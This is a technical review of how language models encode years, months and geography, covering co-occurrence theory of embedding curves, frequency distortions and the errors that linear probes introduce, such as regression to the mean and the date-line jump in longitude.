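Year vectors can lie along a curve, so the straight-line distance between two years may differ from the distance along the curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a curve for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small.

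### Which year is the present?

No one seems to have published a replication of the full experiment. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite the logarithmic result in *Time Travel Engine* but don't retest it. They study the language of different eras, from Old English to modern English, which forms a continuous curve in the activations.

In the closest follow-up, *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a passage with dated events, stated a "current time", and asked how close an event was to it. They repeated this with different current times. Ratings peaked at the stated present and declined over the 50 years on either side, more steeply toward the future. Beyond 50 years, Qwen3-30B gave ratings near zero, while Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini fluctuated and sometimes rated distant events as close. The ratings don't follow a smooth logarithmic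 curve. The prompt also supplied the present and asked about closeness directly, so the experiment can't show that models adopt a reference year unprompted.

Other evidence suggests that a model treats more than one year as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The year at which the past tense stops being more likely is one estimate of the model's present. Across 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 2022, three years before the reference year that Li and colleagues used.

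When asked directly for the current year, the models give an answer they learned later, from the examples used to fine-tune them. This answer can differ from the year at which their verb tenses switch. When a prompt told one fine-tuned version of OLMo2-1B that it was some other year, the model repeated that year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years tried, but its verb tenses switched at the right year for only 1.7%. In a rating task, a model could use the year it states, the year its verb tenses imply, or neither.

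The tense result also allows a simpler explanation of the similarity ratings, without a logarithm. If a model learns from text a fairly sharp boundary between past and future, the reference distance would reflect that boundary, which accounts for nearly all of the variation in that distance.

There is some evidence that recent decades are spaced fairly evenly. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, decoded the years 1990 to 2024 from activations with a linear readout. In languages with plenty of training text, how well the readout worked was the strongest predictor of success at date problems. On a strict logarithmic scale centred on 2025, the step from 2023 to 2024 would be 24 times as long as the step from 1990 to 1991, so a straight line should fit these decades worst. The linear readout may still be compatible with a logarithmic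 scale. Cacioli points out that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so linear probes can work there. A probe can also combine many directions in the activations to straighten the curve.

### Dating events is a different task

All of these experiments give the model a year. The name of a battle or a historical figure usually contains no digits, so a model has to link the name to a date, possibly the wrong one, before any compression of the years could matter.

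Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked six models to date events listed on Wikipedia between 1750 and 2023. The share of exactly correct years ranged from 53% for Llama 3.1 to 77% for GPT-4. Llama 3.1's worst answer was off by more than 300 years, and many of its wrong answers were too recent. That bias could come from recent dates being more common in text rather than from a squeezed timeline. Testing for squeezing would mean comparing the errors for old and recent events and checking whether the answers for the old ones bunch together.

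In the same study, Wallat and colleagues asked models which of two events came first. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time for events in the same year and 87% for events a century apart, while Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 did no better than chance for almost every gap. If models squeeze distant years together, they should find a 30-year gap harder to judge in the eighteenth century than in the twentieth. The study grouped results by the size of the gap but not by century, so this prediction remains untested.

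It would also have to allow for how dates are written. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao found that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits dates before 2000 more than dates since 2010, and that heavy splitting was associated with drops in accuracy of up to 10 percentage points on unusual dates. Old dates can therefore be harder for a model even if its internal timeline is evenly spaced.

A model also doesn't necessarily look up facts by moving along one shared timeline. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) tested this with questions whose answers depend on the year. If changing the year shifted every activation in the same way, you could measure the shift on some people or organisations and apply it to others. The shared shift reproduced only a small part of the effect of changing the year. Most of the effect was specific to the person or organisation, so even if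 we measure precisely how a model spaces the bare years, we may learn little about where it places events in those years.

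## How word statistics produce maps, timelines and their errors

People tend to mention a place alongside nearby places, and a year alongside nearby years. Karkada and colleagues show mathematically how this habit can produce the maps and timelines that probes recover from language models. Their theory also implies that years at the ends of a timeline can be squeezed together even when people write about every year in the same way.

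They prove their results for *static word embeddings*, which give each word one vector, the same in every context, based on which words occur near it. They then look for the same shapes in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model Google released in 2024.

### Counting pairs and correcting for frequency

The theory starts from a table of how often each pair of words appears close together. Karkada and colleagues built one from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart, gave closer pairs more weight, and kept the 25,000 most common words.

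Raw counts mostly show which words are common. London probably appears near Leeds more often than Wakefield does, although Wakefield is next door to Leeds, because London appears nearly everywhere. The correction compares each count with chance. Let $P_i$ be the probability that a word drawn from the text is word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that a pair of nearby words is $i$ and $j$. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The corrected value is

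$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

This is 0 when the pair appears as often as chance predicts, 0.67 when it appears twice as often, and −2 when it never appears. For pairs that aren't too far from chance, it is very close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

Embedding methods such as word2vec are in effect trained to produce vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) The best solution builds the vectors from the table's *principal components*. Each component assigns one number to every word, and the components are ranked from the one that explains the most of the table to the one that explains the least. An embedding with 1,000 entries per word keeps the first 1,000.

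### From distances to waves

Now take a set of words that have positions, such as years on a line, months on a ring or states on a map. The central assumption is

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde{C}(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

How much more often than chance two years appear together depends only on the gap between them, so it is the same for 1750 and 1760 as for 1950 and 1960. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because sliding both years along the line by the same amount changes nothing. The corrected table $M$ then depends only on distance too. For months and years, they found that it falls off roughly exponentially:

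$$C(\Delta x) = e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$$

The number $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*. At a distance of $\sigma$, the association has fallen to 37% of its maximum.

This produces waves because the table acts as a blur. If you multiply a list of values, one for each year, by the table, each year's new value is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with nearby years counting most. Blurring a wave lowers its height but keeps its wavelength. It nearly flattens rapid waves but leaves slow ones mostly intact. The principal components are the patterns that the table rescales without changing their shape, so they are waves, and the slowest ones come first.

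On a ring, the first two components are a sine and a cosine that each go round once, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. A line has ends, which makes the problem harder, but Karkada and colleagues solved it for the exponential kernel. On a line from −1 to 1, the odd-numbered components are proportional to $\sin(k_n x)$ and the even-numbered ones are cosines, shifted so that they average zero. For odd $n$, the wavenumber $k_n$ solves

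$$k_n = \frac{(n+1)\pi}{2} - \arctan(\sigma k_n)$$

and the variance of the points along any component is proportional to

$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}$$

Higher wavenumbers have smaller variances, so the later components are both more rapid and fainter.

### An evenly written line that folds back

For example, when the kernel width is 1, the first component is proportional to $\sin(2.03x)$. Over four equal steps of 0.25 outward from the centre of the line, the component changes by 0.49, 0.36, 0.15 and −0.10. The third increase is less than a third of the first, and the component decreases over the last step.

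Suppose the line stands for the years 1700 to 2020, so that 1860 is at the centre and each step is 40 years. The component rises until about 1984 and then falls, which gives 2020 the same value as 1948. The same thing happens in reverse at the other end. The component folds back near 2020 because the last year, unlike those in the middle, has neighbours on only one side, and the missing neighbours lower its value in the weighted sum. The imaginary text does not neglect early or recent years, since its statistics are even by construction. The equation for $k_n$ shows that the first component turns back before the end for any kernel width. A narrow kernel makes it turn sooner, but always at least halfway from the centre to the end.

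This squeezing bunches the most recent years together as much as the earliest ones, whereas the logarithmic compression described in the previous section affects only dates far from the present.

Statisticians knew about the effect long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed and converted this into a dissimilarity with the same exponential curve. The members of each party fell along a horseshoe-shaped curve, ordered roughly from left to right. The most extreme members were slightly closer to the centre than the tips were.

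A horseshoe keeps the order of the points. In the example, 1948 and 2020 share a value on the first component but differ on the second, so the vectors still distinguish them. The second component can't help a linear probe, though, because it is symmetric about the centre and gives 1700 and 2020 the same value. The probe has to use the third and fifth components, which are proportional to $\sin(4.91x)$ and $\sin(7.98x)$. The best combination of all three is approximately

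$$0.73\sin(2.03x) - 0.16\sin(4.91x) + 0.06\sin(7.98x)$$

The table gives the positions that a linear probe would assign in this example, with no noise in the vectors.

| True position | Component 1 only | Components 1 and 3 | Components 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
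| R² over the whole line | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.997 |

With three components, the points are back in the right order and R² is nearly perfect, but the end of the line is still at 0.87. On a timeline from 1700 to 2020, the probe would place 2020 at about 1999. Each extra component reduces the error, but later components have less variance, so noise in the vectors hides them first. The third has 20% of the first's variance, and the fifth has 8%.

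The same squeezing appears in two dimensions. When Karkada and colleagues applied the exponential kernel to a square grid of points, the leading components reproduced the centre accurately but distorted the edges. The set of places in a dataset usually has an edge, even though the Earth's surface does not, so places near that edge may be harder to decode even if people write about them as much as anywhere else.

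### How many components a probe needs

Karkada and colleagues also prove a general result about linear decoding. If a probe can use the $r$ strongest components, there is a set of weights for which the unexplained share of the variation satisfies

$$1 - R^2 \le \frac{12}{\pi^2 (r-1)}$$

for positions in one dimension. In two dimensions, the limit is

$$1 - R^2 \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{\pi}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{-1}$$

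Fourteen components are enough to guarantee an R² of 0.9 for a timeline, and 145 are enough for a map. These are upper limits, and a real timeline may need fewer because the proof assumes a harder case. In the proof, the line closes into a ring, or the map wraps around at its edges, so the coordinate has to jump where the ends meet. The open line in the example has no jump, and one component is enough for an R² of 0.95.

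The result helps explain why high probe scores are so common. A weighted sum of a few dozen slow waves can approximate latitude, so a model doesn't need to store latitude as a number. However, the proof uses a probe fitted to every point at once, so it doesn't imply that a probe trained on some regions would correctly place the others.

To test the prediction, Karkada and colleagues trained probes on Wikipedia embeddings for 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020, gradually increasing the number of components. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. Once the number of components reached the number of training years, the probe could fit those years perfectly, but its error on the other 60 rose sharply. A suitable penalty on large weights removed this peak.

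### Months, years and states

The months fit the theory well. In Wikipedia, the corrected association between two months declines with the time between them, counting December and January as adjacent, and the months form a circle in both the embeddings and Gemma's activations. May is the exception. The word is also a verb, so it appears in many sentences unrelated to the calendar, and its embedding lies away from its place on the circle. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components of the embeddings. Gemma misplaces May in the same way when given only the word. But when the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the error fades over successive layers, so a model can use context to remove a distortion present in the word counts.

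The embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow a bent open curve, as the formula predicts. The curve has small kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years have unusual associations, which breaks the symmetry. Gemma's activations have a further irregularity unrelated to history. The model reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations.

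The evidence for the map of the 48 contiguous US states is weaker. Karkada and colleagues assumed an association of $10e^{-d/20}$, where $d$ is the distance in degrees between the centres of two states. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye instead of fitting a curve to counts of state names. They compared maps of the resulting components with maps from Wikipedia embeddings, Gemma and a related Google embedding model. In all of them, the leading components vary slowly across the country. But the paper reports no measure of fit, and it leaves out Gemma's first component because that mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest. The comparison shows that distance alone can produce components like those from the embeddings and models, but not that distance is all that matters in the text.

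Across these tests, the theory predicts the components' wavelengths and relative sizes better than their absolute sizes. The proofs assume that the corrected table has no negative eigenvalues, but the table from Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

### Removing the months from each other's company

Embeddings can arrange the months in a circle without using counts of how often months appear together, for example in date ranges. Karkada and colleagues replaced every month-with-month count with the value expected by chance, which sets those entries of the corrected table to zero. In embeddings with 1,000 entries per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order (again leaving out May), and the dot products between them came close to the values that the researchers had deleted.

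The information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the mathematical version of this idea, every word $i$ has its own season $t_i$, and its probability at time of year $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

where $g$ is highest at zero. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

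$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

where $K$ depends only on the gap between the two seasons. The symmetry therefore holds for all seasonal words, and the months are just 12 of them. They account for 144 entries in a table of 625 million, too few to change its strongest components much.

The circle depends on compression. If the vectors had as many entries as there are words, they could reproduce every deleted value exactly, and the circle would disappear. With only 1,000 entries per word, the embedding has to rely on broad patterns, including the seasons.

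A test with very small tables also supports the explanation. When Karkada and colleagues used only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, the months still came out in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen", the months no longer came out in order.

They suggest that geography works the same way, although they ran the deletion test only on months. If so, a town's position on a decoded map depends on its association with words for climate, food, currencies and languages, as well as on sentences that mention it with its neighbours.

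### Rare mention and uneven association

The correction for frequency suggests a distinction between two ways text can treat a region differently. The next three paragraphs are an inference from the formula, not a result that Karkada and colleagues report.

Suppose people wrote about a town half as often as they do now, but in the same kinds of sentences. Both $P_{ij}$ and $P_i$ would halve, so the corrected association would stay the same, but the estimate would be less reliable because it would rest on fewer sentences. A pair expected to appear 100 times will typically be off by about 10, or 10%, while a pair expected to appear 4 times will be off by about 2, or 50%. Rare mention by itself should therefore add scatter to the estimated positions of a region's towns without shifting them all in the same direction.

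Text displaces a place on the model's map only if it associates that place with the wrong locations. Suppose a town is at 0.5 on the line from −1 to 1, and 70% of its mentions are in sentences typical of its surroundings. The other 30% are in sentences typical of a place at −0.5, perhaps because a government there once ruled the town. If the town's vector is a mixture in the same proportions, an accurate linear probe will put it at $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = 0.2$. More text in the same proportions wouldn't correct this error.

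Ties of language or empire could affect a whole country in this way. Towns in a former French colony might appear in text near French words and institutions often enough to shift toward France on the decoded map. No study seems to have tested this.

Studies of newspapers do show that distance explains only part of which places people mention together. Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, examined more than 500,000 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the top 100 cities in the contiguous United States. They fitted a "gravity model", in which the number of articles that mention both cities is

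$$c_{ij} \propto \frac{c_i c_j}{d_{ij}^{\,\beta}}$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the numbers of articles that mention each city and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. This has the same form as the symmetry assumption, but with a power of distance instead of an exponential. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.23, which means that doubling the distance reduces joint mentions by only 15%.

The figure also varied a lot by topic. $\beta$ was 0.61 for disasters, so doubling the distance cut joint mentions by about a third. It was 0.32 for politics, 0.08 for sport and 0.03 for "human interest" stories, which include celebrity news. New York and Los Angeles appeared together mainly in articles about celebrities and the arts. A model trained mostly on such articles would have little evidence that the two cities are on opposite sides of a continent.

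Hu and colleagues counted joint mentions anywhere in an article, which probably weakens the effect of distance compared with a window of 16 words. The source of the text also matters. Hu and colleagues cite work by Hecht and Moxley that found nearby places more closely related in Wikipedia in 22 languages. But *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) found no significant relation between distance and the similarity of city names in a network of words that appear together on Twitter.

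### Does rarity only add noise?

Experiments on trained models suggest that rare mention does more than add noise. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) studied BERT, an early language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. For each of 500 words, it measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the word's vectors from ten sentences. More common words tended to need larger balls, with a correlation of 0.63 between the radius and the logarithm of frequency.

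Country names followed a similar pattern, with the balls for African and Central American countries on average 15% smaller than those for North American ones. The names were also harder to tell apart. On a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, the United States scored 0.7 or more with only one other country, while the average South American country reached that score with 31.

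In BERT, less common names had more similar vectors. If rarity only added noise, you would expect their vectors to be less similar, because independent errors push vectors in different directions.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether this was because some countries appear in more varied sentences. They put every country name into identical sentences, such as one about wanting to visit the country and try its food, and the regional differences remained. This controls for variation in the test sentences but not in the training data. If English-language text describes many African countries in similar terms, BERT could have learned similar vectors for them however often their names appeared. A multilingual version of BERT, trained with Wikipedia text in 104 more languages, had much the same regional pattern.

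Changing the training text can separate the effects of frequency and association. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several invented words, chosen at random. The first invented word appeared about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, so they had different frequencies but nearly the same contexts. After training word2vec on this text, Wilson and Schakel found that the rarer words had shorter vectors and that the vectors' direction drifted steadily as frequency fell. With such similar contexts, uneven association can't explain the drift.

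Shuffling the text gives an even cleaner test, because it removes every association between words and leaves only their frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) trained embeddings on a shuffled Wikipedia and found that the similarity between words still depended on how common they were. Common words were the most alike, the reverse of the pattern in BERT, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the type of model. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) used shuffled text to compare two measures of whether a word leans male or female. The measure based on embeddings varied strongly with frequency, while the one based on pointwise mutual information, which is almost the same as the corrected table, showed no clear dependence.

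The correction therefore works on the counts, but training can bring frequency back into the vectors. As a result, rarely mentioned places in a trained model may share a systematic shift as well as having more scatter.

A shared shift may not appear on a decoded map, because a linear probe can ignore any direction in the vectors that is unrelated to latitude or longitude. But frequency is related to geography. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) found that the frequency of a country's name in training text is highly correlated with the size of its economy, and the largest economies are mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. A probe could therefore learn to treat signs of frequency as weak evidence of latitude, and then misplace rarely mentioned northern towns. This is also an inference. The study of Pythia models in the section on regions found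 only a mild relation between country-name counts and probe error, and it didn't check the direction of the errors.

Too little text may also prevent a linear pattern from forming. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in the OLMo and GPT-J models. If the two items in a relation appeared together often enough on average, a simple linear formula was very likely to link their activations, even early in training. This result concerns raw counts of joint mentions, which the correction for frequency would largely remove. If a region is rarely mentioned, its map could lose detail as well as become more scattered.

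### From word counts to full language models

Activations change with context, so their geometry can differ from that of a static embedding. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested how far word counts can predict activations. They studied attention, which a transformer uses to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they measured the average attention from each type of token to each other type. They then used these averages and the model's weights to predict every token's average activation layer by layer, starting from the input vectors.

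The predictions were accurate for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. In GPT-2, the similarity between predicted and actual averages, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers. The predictions got worse when Adler and colleagues replaced average attention with counts of which words occur within five words of each other, though less so than with any other substitute they tried. These counts therefore capture much of the average geometry, but not how each layer changes it.

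The gap probably grows during training. Early in training, replacing the real attention with average attention didn't make Pythia models of three sizes worse at predicting text. Later, as the models learned to use the particular context, the replacement did make their predictions worse. This agrees with the case of May, where Gemma corrected the position only when the prompt made the meaning clear. However, the 1,000 most frequent tokens include few place names, so the study doesn't directly test the geometry of maps.

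Word counts can also contain structure other than distance. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same corrected table to nouns that form a hierarchy of categories. Towns also belong to a hierarchy of regions and countries. Towns in the same country share a currency, a government and usually a language, so their associations could group them by country even if the text contained little information about where in the country each town lies.

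## Distortions that come from the probe and its data

A probe can misplace a whole region even if the model's activations contain no systematic error about it. This can happen because the fitting method pulls places toward the middle of the map, longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, the dataset covers some regions much more densely than others, and many place names refer to several places. Each of these problems is fairly simple to check for, but researchers have run few of the checks.

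### The pull toward the average

Suppose that the activations carry a noisy signal of latitude with a *reliability* of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in the signal reflects true latitude and the rest is random. Suppose also that the places used to train the probe have an average latitude of 30° N. (Both numbers are illustrative.) For a place at 35° S, the probe's average estimate is

$$30 + 0.6 \times (-35 - 30) = -9$$

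or 9° S, which is 26 degrees too far north. A place at 60° N comes out at 48° N, 12 degrees too far south.

This is regression to the mean. When the signal for a town is extreme, noise has usually contributed to it, so a probe that minimizes squared error discounts extreme signals. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the general result for least-squares predictions $\hat{Y}$ of a quantity $Y$ with average $\mu$:

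$$E(\hat{Y} \mid Y = y) = \mu + R^2\,(y - \mu)$$

The slope equals R², so you can roughly estimate the shrinkage from a published score. For latitude, Barenholtz obtained an R² of 0.76 with Pythia-2.8B and 0.88 with Llama-2-7B. If the average latitude is 30° N, the place at 35° S should appear about 16 degrees too far north on the Pythia map and 8 degrees too far north on the Llama map.

The same applies to timelines. A probe on Llama-2-7B predicted the year of death of historical figures with an R² of 0.78. If the average year were 1400, the probe would on average place a death in the year 2000 at 1868 and a death in 100 BC at AD 230. This squeezes the whole timeline evenly, unlike logarithmic compression.

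Noise in the activations pulls a probe's predictions toward the average of its training data. A probe trained mainly on southern places would therefore shift northern ones south.

Shrinkage could explain part of the regional pattern in the Pythia models, whose errors were larger further south. It produces larger errors further from the average, and a dataset dominated by northern places has a northern average. It would also explain why the relation with latitude weakened as the models grew. As R² approaches 1, the squared displacement falls in proportion to $(1-R^2)^2$, but the variance of the scatter falls only in proportion to $R^2(1-R^2)$, so scatter makes up more of the remaining error. However, errors were also large in South Asia, which is probably not far from the average latitude. If shrinkage is the main cause, errors should increase both north and south of the average. *On the Scaling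 Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* reports a straight-line correlation with latitude, which can't show whether they do.

Shrinkage also bears on two results that Gurnee and Tegmark took as evidence about the model. In one, the probe placed held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong position, and they concluded that it had memorized how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern if the predicted positions fall short of the true ones. Gurnee and Tegmark compared directions but did not report how far the positions fell short.

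In the other test, they gave the probe only the strongest principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true positions rose much faster than R². They again attributed this gap to the conversion between coordinate systems. But for least-squares predictions, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of only 0.49. Rank correlation usually behaves like ordinary correlation, so the squaring could account for much of the gap.

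### Ridge regression and how to correct the shrinkage

The ridge penalty pulls predictions further toward the average because it favours small weights. Suppose it reduces every prediction's distance from the average by another 10%. In the example, the slope falls from 0.60 to 0.54, and the predicted latitude of the place at 35° S moves from 9° S to about 5° S. R² falls only from 0.600 to 0.594. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty by how well the probe predicted left-out training items, so their procedure would select a penalty that shrank predictions more if it reduced noise even slightly.

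The penalty also makes a ridge probe fit the activations as if they were noisier than they are. Adding independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every entry of $n$ activations adds about $n\sigma^2$ to the diagonal of $A^TA$, which is where the ridge formula adds $\lambda$. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) found a matching relation between noise and the ridge penalty in simulated networks.

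Neuroscientists have the same problem when they predict people's ages from brain scans. The predictions are typically too high for young people and too low for old people. Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging*, attribute this to penalties on the weights, noise in the measurements and cut-offs in the range of ages studied. They correct for it by fitting a straight line to the errors against true age and subtracting it.

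*Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* gives an example from brain scans of participants aged 7 to 20. Predicted age rose by 0.77 years for each year of true age, almost exactly what an R² of 0.76 implies. After a correction, the correlation between predicted and true age rose from 0.87 to 0.92. Rescaling the predictions can't change that correlation, so the correction presumably used the participants' true ages. If so, the corrected scores are a poor measure of what the scans reveal about age. A similar correction to a decoded map could still show which regions remain displaced, but the new R² would not be a better score for the model.

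Lee and Chen instead require a slope of 1 while fitting the predictor. Without a ridge penalty, this amounts to stretching the predictions away from their average by a factor of $1/R^2$. The noise stretches too, so the new score is $2 - 1/R^2$. An R² of 0.60 would fall to 0.33, but the 0.911 of Llama-2-70B would fall only to about 0.90. Removing the average pull would therefore barely lower the scores of the most accurate maps. None of the map studies seems to have done this or reported the slope.

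Stretching the whole map by a single factor wouldn't be enough if the activations carry a weaker signal of position for some regions than for others, because the pull toward the average is stronger where the signal is weaker. To check for this, researchers could decode each name after several different prompts and use the agreement between the estimates as a measure of local reliability. They could then compare each region's displacement with the amount that its reliability predicts. Any excess would be better evidence that the activations themselves contain a systematic error. However, a model that makes the same mistake after every prompt would look reliable. There doesn't seem to be a published version of this test.

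### Longitude and the date line

The jump in longitude at the antimeridian, which the date line roughly follows, can distort the map far beyond the Pacific. If a probe puts an island at 179° E when it is at 179° W, the true error is 2 degrees, or about 220 kilometres at the equator, but subtracting the two longitudes gives 358 degrees. Once squared, this counts as much as 2,000 errors of 8 degrees, which is about the median longitude error for Llama-2-7B. Fitting the probe to avoid a few errors of this kind will make it less accurate elsewhere.

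The jump also affects the scoring. When Barenholtz kept Oceania out of the training data, the median longitude error for Pythia-2.8B was 181 degrees. Two places can't be more than 180 degrees of longitude apart, so at least some of these errors were measured the long way around the globe.

One remedy is to predict positions on a globe. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023) gives the standard conversion from latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$:

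$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

These coordinates have no break, so Fiji and Samoa are only about 0.18 Earth radii apart.

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, trained linear probes to predict the three coordinates from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On held-out places, the average straight-line distance through the Earth between the true and predicted positions was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres). The post gives no comparable error for a flat map and no errors by region, so we can't tell whether the globe fixes the problem in Oceania.

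Regression to the mean would still affect the globe. The average position of places spread over the Earth's surface is inside the Earth, so predictions pulled toward that average fall below the surface. The post's pictures enlarge the predicted globe by 50% to make it easier to see, which also hides any inward shift.

You can also keep latitude and longitude as outputs but change how the probe measures its errors. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes on two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, as part of a study of whether models use geographic information. Alongside ordinary squared error, they tried a loss they call GeoDist, the distance over the surface of a sphere of radius $r$:

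$$d = 2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

The sine of half of 358 degrees equals the sine of half of 2 degrees, so the jump in longitude disappears. The cosines account for how a degree of longitude narrows toward the poles.

The two losses gave very different maps of cities in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Japan. With squared error, the cities formed shapeless blobs, and China and Japan were mixed together. With GeoDist, each country's cities clustered in its own territory, and the outlines of the United States and China were faintly visible. Both maps came from the same GPT-Neo activations, so the probe caused the blobs.

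The formula for a sphere is in the loss, not in GPT-Neo, so the better map doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned the geometry of the world, as Chen and colleagues suggest it does. The comparison also changes more than the geometry. GeoDist adds up distances rather than squared distances, which makes the probe less sensitive to very large errors, and Chen and colleagues fitted the probe by gradual optimization instead of solving for the weights directly. Either change could have improved the map. A probe trained on squared distances over the sphere would help separate these effects. The plotted map also has no countries near the date line, where GeoDist should help most.

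Feuerstein and colleagues asked whether text embeddings capture that longitude is a loop. They took heavily viewed populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and divided them into three stretches of longitude, one of which crosses the date line. Within each stretch, they ranked the places by position along a direction in the embeddings. Kendall's τ measures how well the ranking matches the true order, from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (perfect).

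| Stretch | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 89% |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 73% |
| Tokyo to Manhattan, across the date line | 0.848 | 92% |

The best result came from the stretch of longitude that crosses the date line, which suggests that the break there comes from how we number longitude, not from the embeddings. This result doesn't show that the embeddings contain a loop, because three separate rankings don't have to join up. The text given to the model also included each place's country ("Manhattan, United States"), so much of the ranking could come from ordering countries. A stronger test would be to look for a single plane in the embeddings where all the places lie in the right order around a loop. Feuerstein and colleagues say they are working on a circular projection.

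Cartographers measure distortion at each point of a map with Tissot's indicatrix, which shows how a projection stretches small circles drawn on the globe. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) adapts this to networks that turn coordinates into vectors. One such network, GeoCLIP, has a clear break at the antimeridian, where its vectors for points just either side were 1.04 to 1.30 apart, on a scale where the maximum is 2. These networks accept any coordinates, while a language model needs a place name. The method could still work on a map decoded from a language model in areas with many named places, where it would distinguish local stretching from displacement.

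### Which places are in the dataset

The world dataset, drawn from widely read English Wikipedia articles, covers the continents unevenly. Barenholtz counted the places on each continent, but only those whose names included a word in GloVe, a set of static word embeddings.

| Continent | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 9,953 | 31% |
| Europe | 9,614 | 29% |
| Asia | 7,104 | 22% |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 11% |
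| Africa | 2,406 | 7% |

The dataset has four times as many places in Europe as in Africa, although Africa has about twice as many people. The GloVe requirement may exaggerate this imbalance. It removed about 15% of the names, and a vocabulary learned from English text probably lacks more African names than European ones.

Uneven sampling determines both the average toward which the probe pulls its predictions and which errors matter most during training. If every place in Europe and Africa had the same error, Europe would contribute four times as much to the total, so training favors clues that work in Europe. But the number of places can't explain the whole regional pattern. Oceania has more places in the dataset than Africa, yet Oceania stood out for its large errors in Pythia-1B.

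The mix of place types also varies by country. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the dataset than any other country. A probe could learn to associate stations with Britain and then place a station in India too close to Europe, even if the model represents its location accurately.

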